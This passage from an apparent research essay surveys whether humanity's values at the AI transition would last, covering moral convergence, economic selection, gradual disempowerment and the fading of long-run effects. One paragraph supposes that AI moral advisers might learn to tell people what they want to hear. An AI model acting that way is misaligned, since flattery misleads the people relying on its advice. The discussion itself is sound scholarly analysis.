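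In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill used "lock-out" to mean fixing in place a process that is deliberately open-ended. His examples were the US Constitution, which at its best allows experiment and protects free speech, and a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. The ban would itself be a binding decision, but it would prevent today's governments from dividing up space before anyone knew how to do it well. MacAskill calls the broader aim viatopia, a society that does not yet know its final destination but has the resources, wisdom and flexibility to find a good one.

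*Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises, from a liberal standpoint, both this approach and the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would make itself safe and then deliberate about what to do with the universe. It argues that both proposals sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice, and that it would be better to adapt existing liberal institutions than to invent radical new ones. Either course would still involve choosing some institutions to carry through the AI transition, at the risk of choosing badly.

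Waiting can also make mutually beneficial agreements harder to reach. In March 2026, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* made a case for some binding agreements early in the intelligence explosion, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. People who do not know whether they will be strong or weak have a reason to accept terms that benefit everyone, but once they find out, the strong can demand more. The proposal includes safeguards, such as a limit on the share of future resources that anyone could stake and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when made.

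## The case that reflection would lead to the same values anyway

Moral convergence is the tendency of people with different starting values to reach the same ones after enough reflection. If everyone would converge in this way, it matters much less whose values are in place when advanced AI arrives. A government with cruel or foolish aims would drop them once AI advisers had helped it think them through, so starting with good aims would only get a government to the same values sooner.

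In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly reject this idea, but they found it popular among people who read their drafts. A surprising number thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, because the dictator would work out what was truly valuable and then want to bring it about.

Wanting to bring it about is a demanding condition. Many people are devoted to a particular cause, such as fighting racism, and would not switch if they learned that something else did more good. Moorhouse and MacAskill mean people who want to do whatever is best, even if that is something they would never have guessed.

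### Why people might come to agree

Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Two people who both object to needless suffering might treat fish very differently because only one believes that fish feel pain, and better science could end that dispute without changing anyone's values. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, lists other ways to explain disagreement without giving up on moral truth. People may apply the same principle in different circumstances, such as scarcity and plenty, or disagree about a non-moral question, such as whether God exists. They may also be repeating the biases of their culture.

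AI might also be better at moral philosophy than people are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted by Moorhouse and MacAskill, speculates that progress on the oldest philosophical problems has been slow because the human brain is unsuited to them, and compares our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that AI will very probably reason about ethics better than any human. Each person could then run billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* adds that evolution produced human philosophical ability while selecting for something else, whereas AI developers will probably aim at it more directly.

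Training such an adviser could be difficult, however. Moorhouse pointed out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of examples with uncontroversial answers. People often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, so AI systems might learn to tell them what they want to hear. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, warns that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. If so, nobody could check the systems' answers against known correct ones.

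Wealth might also make people's choices more alike, because richer people sacrifice less when they give. A tenth house adds less to its owner's life than the first did, but sparing a thousandth animal from suffering does about as much good as sparing the first. Economists can represent this with a utility function f(x) + y, where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on others, and f rises more and more slowly as x grows. The person spends on themselves until another dollar would bring no more satisfaction than giving it away, and gives away the rest. If they reach that point at $1 million a year, someone with $2 million a year gives away half, and someone with $1 billion a year gives away 99.9%. A very rich society would then spend most of its resources on doing good, even if its members had only a weak wish to do so.

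But not all selfish desires fade like this. Someone might want ever more copies of themselves, or more galaxies than a rival has. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion of that, or 6%. This share understates their generosity in one respect, because they reinvest most of what they earn, and gifts may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. A larger problem with the argument from wealth is that generous people can want different things. One may devote a fortune to spreading a religion and another to ending animal farming.

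### Huemer's argument from history

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks values are already converging. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) points to the spread of liberal values to defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He defines liberal values as treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

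Huemer argues that liberalism in general has triumphed in human history "because liberalism is correct." The historical changes he seeks to explain are large. An estimated 10% to 30% of people in primitive societies were killed by other people. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal everywhere.

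Huemer compares ethics with science. Ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois told different stories about the origin of the earth, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about it. If people can sometimes recognise moral truths, their moral beliefs should converge in a similar way over centuries. This only requires some people to be slightly less biased than their neighbours and to persuade them to change their views a little. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted his position, a later generation could more easily extend tolerance to atheists.

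Huemer rejects the main rival explanations. He argues that genes change too slowly to explain why the United States ended legal segregation in the 1960s. He also argues that if slavery, torture, war and the exclusion of women from voting had each lost support for a separate economic reason, it would be a remarkable coincidence that all the changes fitted one coherent moral outlook.

Hopster replies that the changes were connected. Opponents of slavery and of racism had much the same enemy, and campaigners for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights. Countries also influenced one another by example, negotiation and force. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after the Second World War. Many countries became richer and more industrial over the same period, and these economic changes may have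 altered their values.

Hopster adds that people dislike being inconsistent. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat can be pressed to explain the difference. The owner might then give up the meat, which would not require perceiving any moral truth. But consistency alone does not determine which of the two views changes, and Hopster acknowledges that it can also lead people to care about fewer others.

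Copying weakens the evidence about contingency, though it does not show that a belief is false, since countries learn astronomy from one another too. If liberal values spread from a few powerful countries, their success in nearly 200 countries is closer to one observation than to 200, and one observation is little evidence of how often history would have turned out the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might have been less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. They add that people today would probably see the past as progress in either case, because they would judge it by the values they inherited from it.

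Some changes have also gone in a direction that Huemer's liberals would not welcome. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Huemer finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, and factory farming is a change in practice more than in attitudes. His definition of liberalism also covers only persons. Still, the treatment of animals got worse while the standing of people rose, so the trend is a poor guide to how groups that cannot speak for themselves will be treated.

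### What surveys show

The World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, gives more direct evidence on whether values are converging. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite its finding that societies tend to move from traditional to secular values as they industrialise and then shift towards knowledge-based work. They also tend to move from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and personal freedom.

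But countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. The survey included 40 questions about values in all of its first seven waves. National averages moved apart on 27 of them, based on the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread between countries, measured by the standard deviation of their average answers, rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Different countries took part in different waves, which could distort the comparison. However, among 33 countries with data from each decade, values were also more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s. They did not become significantly more distinctive in the 2010s.

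Some of this divergence might be temporary. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, but Hong Kong may be following the same path more slowly. Australia and Pakistan are harder to explain this way. Between their first and last surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

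Neighbouring countries have meanwhile become more alike, so values are similar within regions but differ globally. Disagreement has grown within some countries and shrunk within others. In the United States, political views moved further apart between 2008 and 2020.

These results count against the idea that wealth and contact between cultures are enough to produce agreement. They are much weaker evidence about whether reflection would do so, because few respondents had spent years examining their values and none had a superintelligent adviser.

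### Why agreement today may not last

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, which might suggest that they share the same basic values. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. Once technology has met such needs, they may want very different things. The first might favour constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

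The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism*, compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. With unlimited power, the utilitarians might fill the universe with drugged, blissful rats, while the believers might have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Few utilitarians or believers would endorse these caricatures, but the example shows that agreement about familiar cases is weak evidence of agreement about unfamiliar ones.

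People also have practical reasons to conform, because unusual moral views can cost them friends, trade or safety. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this case to argue that some of today's agreement comes from pressure, which could weaken if groups no longer needed one another. The case also shows that outward conformity can turn into sincere belief, so pressure may produce lasting agreement. What people agree on would then depend on who had the power to apply that pressure.

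A further reply is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two people who start at the same place and walk in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as a partly random walk. If each person's views wander randomly and independently, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

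This model assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, but whether anything would is the point in dispute. If better arguments pull them even weakly towards one place, the distance between them eventually stops growing. The model therefore shows that people who agree now could diverge later, but not whether to expect them to. Even with such a pull, technology could increase the differences between people, since some may stay much as they are while others redesign their minds or rely on AI advisers with different training.

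### With and without moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that convergence faces a serious obstacle whether or not moral realism is true.

If moral realism is true, people with excellent advice could well come to believe the same moral claims. But the truth might strike most of them as strange, and might require them to do things they don't want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out the truth, just as many avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and ignore it, like people who believe they should give but don't. Huemer's account relies on the more hopeful premise that people tend to abolish practices they regard as seriously unjust.

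If realism is false, nothing outside people's own attitudes makes a moral view correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, which says that what is good from a person's point of view depends on that person's preferences. The simplest form uses people's present preferences, which plainly differ. A more sophisticated form uses the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. But a subjectivist has no obvious reason to accept one ideal process for everyone. People could choose different processes, giving more or less weight to their first intuitions, to simplicity or to consistency, and could stop when the results strayed too far from what they cared about at the start.

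Even people who agreed on a moral theory would have many details to settle. Two utilitarians might both want as much happiness as possible but disagree about which experiences are happiest, or which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare hoping that shared human preferences would settle these details to hoping that two people would pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

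Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from arguments about AI. Some researchers fear that an AI system with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future if it pursued them with enough power. They argue that reality corrects false beliefs but not values, so an AI system that reflects on its goals could end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks why this would not apply to humans, whose values are also a mix of conflicting impulses. People resemble one another more than they resemble AI systems, but Carlsmith calls convergence among humans a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Carlsmith still expects that many people would use great power far better than a badly misaligned AI system would.

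These arguments are strongest against exact agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill need near-exact agreement because they believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A broad value can win acceptance with much less agreement, so convergence can do more to guarantee a broad value than a precisely described one. For example, two utilitarians who disagree about the best possible experience would both object to factory farming. Reflection might therefore make a general concern for animals likely to appear eventually, but leave open how much weight animals should have, or whether to protect wild animals or replace them with happier creatures.

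Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish three possibilities: almost no convergence between beings with different preferences, convergence among humans but not generally with aliens or AI systems, and broad convergence that includes many aliens and AI systems. They think the second, though popular, is less plausible than it looks. Shared biology seems too weak to settle so many details, and anything strong enough to do so, such as much better arguments for one view, would probably affect other minds too.

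They also think that people should act mostly as if convergence were broad, because their effort would achieve more in that case. Suppose first that there is no convergence, and a person with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold. On their numbers, the future gains about a millionth of the value it would have if that person had all the power. Now suppose that convergence is broad, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would achieve 10% of what is possible if it did. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also gain a millionth of what is possible, and they think that a person who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that. This argument does not make broad convergence any more likely.

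### Whether people would act on the results

Superintelligent advice only helps people who want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of discovering and promoting "the good" confusing, expect their own views to survive reflection, or see the person they would become after ideal reflection as an unwelcome stranger. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask for help achieving goals they already have, and people may use AI in the same way. A religious believer or an environmentalist could let an AI adviser question everything except their most important beliefs.

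People may also knowingly reject the results of reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests more important than a stranger's. They would probably still buy the present. Explaining the arguments might not help if people lacked the abilities needed to follow them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

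They offer no survey to support these suspicions, and attitudes could change once people had AI advisers they trusted. Some people would still resist on principle. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future can be great only if its values remain recognisably human, however much moral reflection went into the alternatives. Others expect a great future to be radically different from the present, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Moorhouse thinks it is coherent to trust that future reflection will find what is valuable, and calls such views less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed".

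Universal agreement may not be necessary, since a minority who care about something could trade with people who do not. But such a trade depends on how much power the minority has, so the outcome would still depend on who holds power at the AI transition.

### What convergence does to contingency

If convergence is certain, ΔT in the formulas of MacAskill and colleagues is only the interval before reflection would have produced the same value anyway. Reflection would also limit how long a value it rejects could last. If a movement made cruelty to animals respectable, for example, the effect would last only until people had thought it through. Convergence therefore makes the values it favours less contingent and the values it rejects less persistent.

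Nobody can be certain that reflection would lead to the same values, and even a small doubt greatly increases the difference a movement can be expected to make. Suppose concern for animals would last a million years if a movement established it now. Without the movement, it would either arrive 100 years later through reflection or never arrive. The movement would add 100 years of concern in the first case and a million in the second.

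| | Chance that it arrives anyway | Expected time added (years) | Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence is certain | 100% | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Convergence is 90% likely | 90% | 100,090 | about 0.10 |
| The same, but with a one in three chance that lock-in comes first | 60% | 400,060 | about 0.40 |

If there is a 10% chance that convergence fails, the movement's expected effect is about 1,000 times as large as it would be if convergence were certain. Nearly all of that effect comes from futures in which concern for animals would otherwise never arrive, so the length of the delay hardly matters. These numbers assume that the concern, once established, would always last. The movement would add less if people who failed to converge often argued themselves out of that concern.

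The last row shows the case in which lock-in might come before people have had time to reflect. If it did, those in power would fix the values they already had, even if another century of thought would have changed their minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss other obstacles. Humanity could die out, or evolutionary forces could shape the future without anyone choosing it, even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. People could also adopt a false belief so persuasive that almost everyone who considered it would accept it, and so resistant to doubt that nobody could later escape it.

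## The case that economic conditions and competition select values

Some values may spread because the groups that hold them become richer, stronger or more numerous than others. If this selection is strong enough, what people believe when advanced AI arrives matters less than which kinds of society do well afterwards. A country where most people sincerely support democracy when AI takes over most work could still become a dictatorship within a few generations if dictatorships had by then become richer and better armed than democracies.

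Selection could also explain the spread of liberal values without appeal to moral truth. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that post-industrial societies do better economically when they are liberal and egalitarian. They argue that if this is why liberal values spread, we should not expect the trend to continue once human labour has no economic value.

### How farming and industry changed values

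In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris divides societies by how they get their energy and argues that each way of life rewarded different attitudes. Foragers, who hunt and gather, use about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, including fuel for cooking. The most productive farming societies used roughly 24,000 to 36,000, and rich industrial countries use about 120,000.

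| How far people accept | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by a few | Little | Widely | Little |
| Unequal wealth | Little | Widely | To some extent |
| Male dominance | To some extent | Widely | Little |
| Violence | Fairly widely | Less | Very little |

Foragers moved around too much to accumulate many possessions, and they could walk away from a bully. Farmers had to stay near their fields. Large farming societies also needed irrigation, roads and ports, and those that organised this work from the top down outcompeted the others. Harvests rarely left enough to pay wages that would attract free workers, so landowners forced people to work for them, and their societies came to regard this as right. After industrialisation, factories could pay people enough to come voluntarily, and countries did better when they used the talents of ordinary people.

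Economic conditions and competition can select values without anyone planning it. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), an interview for 80,000 Hours, Morris says that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of people's choices but does not determine what kind of society they have. Some people in Britain credited Parliament with their country's success and concluded that more people should have a vote. Widening the vote turned out to be profitable for Britain as a whole, and many other countries imitated it.

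The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that this pressure seems weaker now. If Australia banned women from working, it would become poorer, but probably nobody would invade, so it could keep its new values. Morris disagreed, arguing that violence has always been only one way of competing and that countries still suffer for bad choices. Wiblin suggested, and Morris accepted, that most people eventually change their minds when they see what they lose by keeping their values. This kind of selection depends on people wanting what richer countries have. If AI could make a society rich whatever its values, this pressure on it would be much weaker.

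Critics doubt that the historical pattern is so neat. In a response included in Morris's book, the classicist Richard Seaford says he thinks democratic Athens is too important to treat as a minor exception among farming societies (Pitetti 2017, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*). Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies, and that the question is how much a problem requires. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, objects that Morris leaves out herding peoples. Their warriors came to rule farming societies in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and India, so a single society could contain a violent ruling class and farmers who were much less keen on violence or hierarchy.

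Ranalli also disputes Morris's view that energy use shapes values. Athens, Venice and London had fairly modern values long before there were factories. Morris attributes this to the extra energy these cities gained through trade, but Ranalli thinks trade itself is a better explanation, because merchants benefit from personal initiative, free thinking and accountable laws. If Ranalli is right, the way people organise their work shapes their values more than how much energy they use. That would make the theory more relevant to AI, which could change who does the work even if energy use stayed the same.

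Selection may also leave more room for choice than Morris allows. Morris calls forced labour "functionally necessary" in farming societies, but Ranalli points out that some did not practise slavery. Values can also change the economy. Ranalli argues that the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment helped create the industrial world in which egalitarian values then did well.

Pitetti objects to dividing the world into separate ages. On a research trip to Kenya, Morris hired local women to fetch water and cook, despite arriving with egalitarian principles, and took this as evidence that farming societies require hierarchy. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy, where values look different depending on a person's place in it. An AI economy might likewise encourage one set of values among owners of AI systems and another among people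 who live on state payments.

The best evidence for Morris's theory is that farmers in distant parts of the world, who had little contact with each other, came to accept similar hierarchies. These cases are much closer to independent tests than the spread of liberal values is, because industry began in one region and spread from there. The evidence that farming favours hierarchy is therefore stronger than the evidence that industry favours democracy, and there is no direct evidence of what an economy without human workers would favour. Morris told Wiblin that nobody knows whether democracies will make the best use of new technologies such as AI. If authoritarian countries do better, others may copy China as they once copied Britain.

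### Democracy and the value of labour

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argues that automation could remove the conditions that have allowed democracy to spread. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and until the last 200 nearly all of them were dictatorships. Trends that last a couple of centuries can easily reverse, as democracy did in ancient Greece. European witch-hunting also took off in the early sixteenth century and had almost disappeared by the early eighteenth.

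Garfinkel uses a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why democracy spread when it did. Elites resist democracy partly because voters may take their property. In a farming society most of this property is land, which a government can easily divide among the poor. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial elites also need educated workers, so they benefit from some things voters want, such as schools. Industrialisation also makes refusing reform more dangerous, because workers in cities can organise more easily, governments need them for mass armies, and unrest does more damage when production depends on long supply chains.

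Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes would no longer hurt elites, machines could suppress protests, and educating the public would no longer make the economy grow. Elites would also have more to fear from voters. Many people might depend on welfare payments while others lived on investments, and it would be obvious that the rich had not earned their wealth by working. Demands for radical redistribution could become more common, and meeting them would disrupt production less than it does now.

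Garfinkel gives about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than do now. The historical argument gives only weak support for such a high figure. Garfinkel lists some trends that reversed but does not count how many lasted, and the spread of Christianity and Islam has not reversed after many centuries. The economic argument explains why the spread of democracy in particular might reverse, although Garfinkel acknowledges that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm.

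Data on modern democracies fit the economic argument. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that high levels of economic development help sustain multiparty politics. It also finds that democracies have survived backsliding more often than they have broken down. These findings are reassuring about the present, but nearly all the rich democracies in that period relied on human workers, so the findings don't show whether wealth or the need for workers protects democracy. AI could make a country much richer while removing its need for workers.

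### Institutions that no longer need people

Countries that rely on oil revenue provide a partial test, because their governments depend less on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites research on these "rentier states". People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a democracy may survive conditions in which it would have struggled to develop. But even oil states need people to staff their police and armies, and AI could replace those people too.

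Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from democracy to almost every large institution. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, and also because institutions need them. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep their support, and its officials can refuse to carry out an order. Companies have to pay workers, who then spend the money on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income.

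Competition could gradually remove people from these roles. A company that requires human approval for its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a government that relies on human officers and administrators may fall behind its rivals. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace. Even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked, companies and governments would have less and less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent this.

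Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without people, this limit would no longer apply, and the ideas that AI systems could most easily understand and pass on might spread the most. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, and these posts became part of the training data for later models. Even models from other companies could then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

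One institution might not be able to correct another. If AI took people's jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People might then live well, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. They would gain nothing by striking and, like farm animals today, would have to rely on the goodwill of those in power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out serious social conflict. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who fear losing their jobs and influence could organise against AI long before they lost either. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse, although resistance might slow it, reverse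 it or lead to different outcomes in different countries.

The criticism goes a little too far, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and suggest ways to protect human influence. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of AI. But Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers have leverage only while someone needs them, so resistance early in the AI transition could succeed where the same resistance 20 years later would fail. If so, democracy's survival could be highly contingent on what people do during a fairly short period.

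### Competition after AI

Robin Hanson thinks competition could keep changing values long after AI arrives. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* distinguishes two processes that MacAskill's book treats together. One power might take over the world and impose its values, or many competing groups might evolve until the values that compete best become the most common. Hanson doubts a takeover is likely, because it would seem to require one AI system to outgrow the rest of the world very suddenly.

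Hanson also denies that immortality makes values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change. Software doesn't age as people do, but programmers keep changing it, and it still deteriorates. These examples show that long life is not enough to keep values stable, but they are weaker evidence that the methods Finnveden and colleagues describe, such as consulting an unchanged copy of the original mind, would fail, because no company or city could use those methods.

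Even if every AI system were aligned with its users, cultural and evolutionary forces could still make people's values very different in 500 years. Nobody has ever had much central control over a civilisation's values. People could still copy successful neighbours or raise children who disagreed with them, and those who cared most about growth could come to own most of the world.

How strongly economic growth selects against a value depends on how much the value slows its holders down. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests as much as it can and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends a little on protecting animals and grows by 4.9%. After 1,000 years, the first group is only about 2.6 times as rich as the second. But if protecting animals cut the second group's growth to 2.5%, the first would be about 30 billion times as rich.

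Growth at 5% for 1,000 years would multiply the first group's wealth by more than a billion trillion, so growth would probably hit physical limits before then. If it stopped, a value that had slowed its holders' growth only slightly could survive with a somewhat smaller share of the world's resources, whereas one that had slowed it a lot might already have almost vanished. Conquest could still eliminate the first kind of value, but only if its holders could not defend themselves.

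MacAskill wants to restrain this kind of competition, because a society can grow faster or have more children than others without being morally better. *What We Owe the Future* suggests, for example, international rules to stop any single country from becoming too populous and a long period of reflection before people make irreversible decisions. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could also impose its own values on everyone. He thinks many people want to limit competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. Competition may eventually make values uniform, but he guesses that a central authority would do so much faster.

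### When values stop affecting who wins

Finnveden and colleagues mention conditions that would mostly stop some values from outcompeting others. Suppose people can easily and reliably give AI systems any final goal, and the systems are equally good at making money, inventing things and fighting wars whatever that goal is. A group that wants to protect animals could then compete as well as one that wants to build monuments. Both would have reason to gain resources first and spend them later, and their shares of the world would depend mainly on what they had at the start.

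Selection would be weaker still if one coalition became dominant, because without serious rivals it could spend resources on its values without risking defeat. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default if people also stopped ageing and no major technologies remained to be invented. They consider this plausible but do not forecast it.

The reply assumes that alignment is possible and requires little time or effort. If it required a lot, groups that took less care over it could move faster. The reply also assumes that the dominant coalition stays united and wants to keep its power. Competition would have continued until a coalition became dominant, so selection might already have influenced which values the winners held.

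It is easiest to assume that groups with different values can compete equally well when their goals can wait. A group can put off building monuments for a thousand years and compete normally in the meantime. But a ban on mistreating digital minds has to apply during the competition, even if rivals profit from mistreating them. So does a requirement that voters approve each major decision, even if this takes weeks and rivals decide in seconds. These values restrict how a group competes, so they could put it at a disadvantage however capable its AI systems were. Impatience is also a disadvantage, because a group that wants results soon will spend resources that a more patient group would invest.

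Where the reply holds, the future is more contingent. If competition no longer favours particular values, the values of whoever holds power at the AI transition could last simply because nothing replaces them.

### What selection does to persistence and contingency

If a value depends on people being economically useful, selection gives it low persistence. Suppose such a value would last 30 years, until AI had replaced most workers, and a campaign extends that to 40. Its persistence (Per) is then 40 years, and its contingency (Con) is a quarter because the campaign added ten of those years.

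A value that competition favours has low contingency because it would probably arise anyway. A campaign that makes such a value arrive ten years early adds only ten years of it, even if the value then lasts for a million years. An event could add a million years if it established a value that does not depend on human labour and that competition neither rewards nor punishes much, provided no later event would have established the same value.

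People may also be able to change what a value depends on. Democracy might outlast governments' need for citizens' labour if citizens first gained secure ownership of AI companies, or a veto over the AI systems that did the work of soldiers and police. But ownership and vetoes need enforcement, and AI systems might be the enforcers. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

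## The case that today's values leave little lasting trace

Competition can remove a value by making its holders poorer or weaker. Sceptics about long-run influence argue that even when values compete well, most effects of a change in values fade until the future is no different, in expectation, from what it would have been anyway. Philosophers call this washing out. Sceptics also argue that nobody can tell in advance whether the effects that do last will be good or bad. Today's values would have low persistence or low contingency if their effects fade, and that uncertainty about lasting effects would leave us unsure whether their significance is positive or negative.

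### How effects fade

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines attempts to make a "persistent difference" to the world by bringing about a better state of affairs, such as recognition of the moral status of some class of beings, in the hope that it will last. The effect ends if the world loses the better state, or if it reaches a point where it would have had that state even without the original effort. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events".

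Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society that cares about animals has a 0.1% chance each year of ceasing to care, and that a society that doesn't care has a 0.4% chance each year of starting to. The difference between the two societies' chances of caring then shrinks by 0.5% a year. A campaign that establishes the concern today adds about 200 expected years of concern, even if civilisation lasts a billion years. In the long run, society cares about animals 80% of the time whether or not the campaign took place. So a value can be common in the distant future even if nothing done today to promote it still has an effect.

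Nobody knows how fast effects fade, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose there is a 99% chance that they fade by 0.5% a year and a 1% chance that they fade by only one part in a million a year. The expected gain from the campaign rises from 200 years to about 10,200, nearly all of it from the unlikely slow fading. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion with more detailed models. The case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Many people are unwilling to base decisions on such probabilities.

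The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that many acts have important long-run effects. Thorstad argues that the probability of an effect on the far future usually falls faster than the size of the effect grows, and that the possible good and bad effects often cancel out in expectation. Longtermism might then be true of a few decisions, such as whether to search for asteroids that could hit the Earth, and false of most others. Decisions about values at the AI transition could still be among the exceptions, but anyone who claims this would have to show why.

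Constant change in values is not enough to make the effects of today's values fade. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral values follow a random walk, with equal chances of getting better or worse at each step. If someone improves them by one step today, their expected level is one step higher at every later time. For the improvement to fade, something must draw societies that start with different values towards the same ones. Moral reflection and economic competition could both do this, so the case for fading partly depends on the arguments for convergence and selection.

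### Looking for traces of old events

Economists have searched for the effects of distant events on modern attitudes, usually by comparing many towns or countries to see whether something that happened there centuries ago predicts how people there behave now. *Persistence: A Critical Review* (Sevilla, 2021), part of the supplementary materials for *What We Owe The Future*, examines seven such papers and re-runs analyses from those with public data. It concludes that the papers together provide moderate evidence of long-term causal effects that pass from parents to children.

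In one of the seven papers, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth asked whether German towns where people attacked Jews during the Black Death, between 1348 and 1350, also saw more anti-Jewish violence in the 1920s and 1930s. They see both as symptoms of a local hostility that survived in some towns but not in others, and do not argue that the medieval attacks caused the modern ones.

Sevilla confirmed the link between medieval and modern violence in data on 320 towns, but it was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in medieval violence was associated with an increase of 0.11 standard deviations in modern violence, and the analysis explained about 5% of the variation between towns. Medieval pogroms predicted votes for the Nazi party in 1928 but not in 1933, and they did not significantly predict the anti-Jewish "Hep Hep" riots of the nineteenth century. Voigtländer and Voth suggest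 that the hostility surfaced only in times of crisis, but Sevilla finds this unconvincing.

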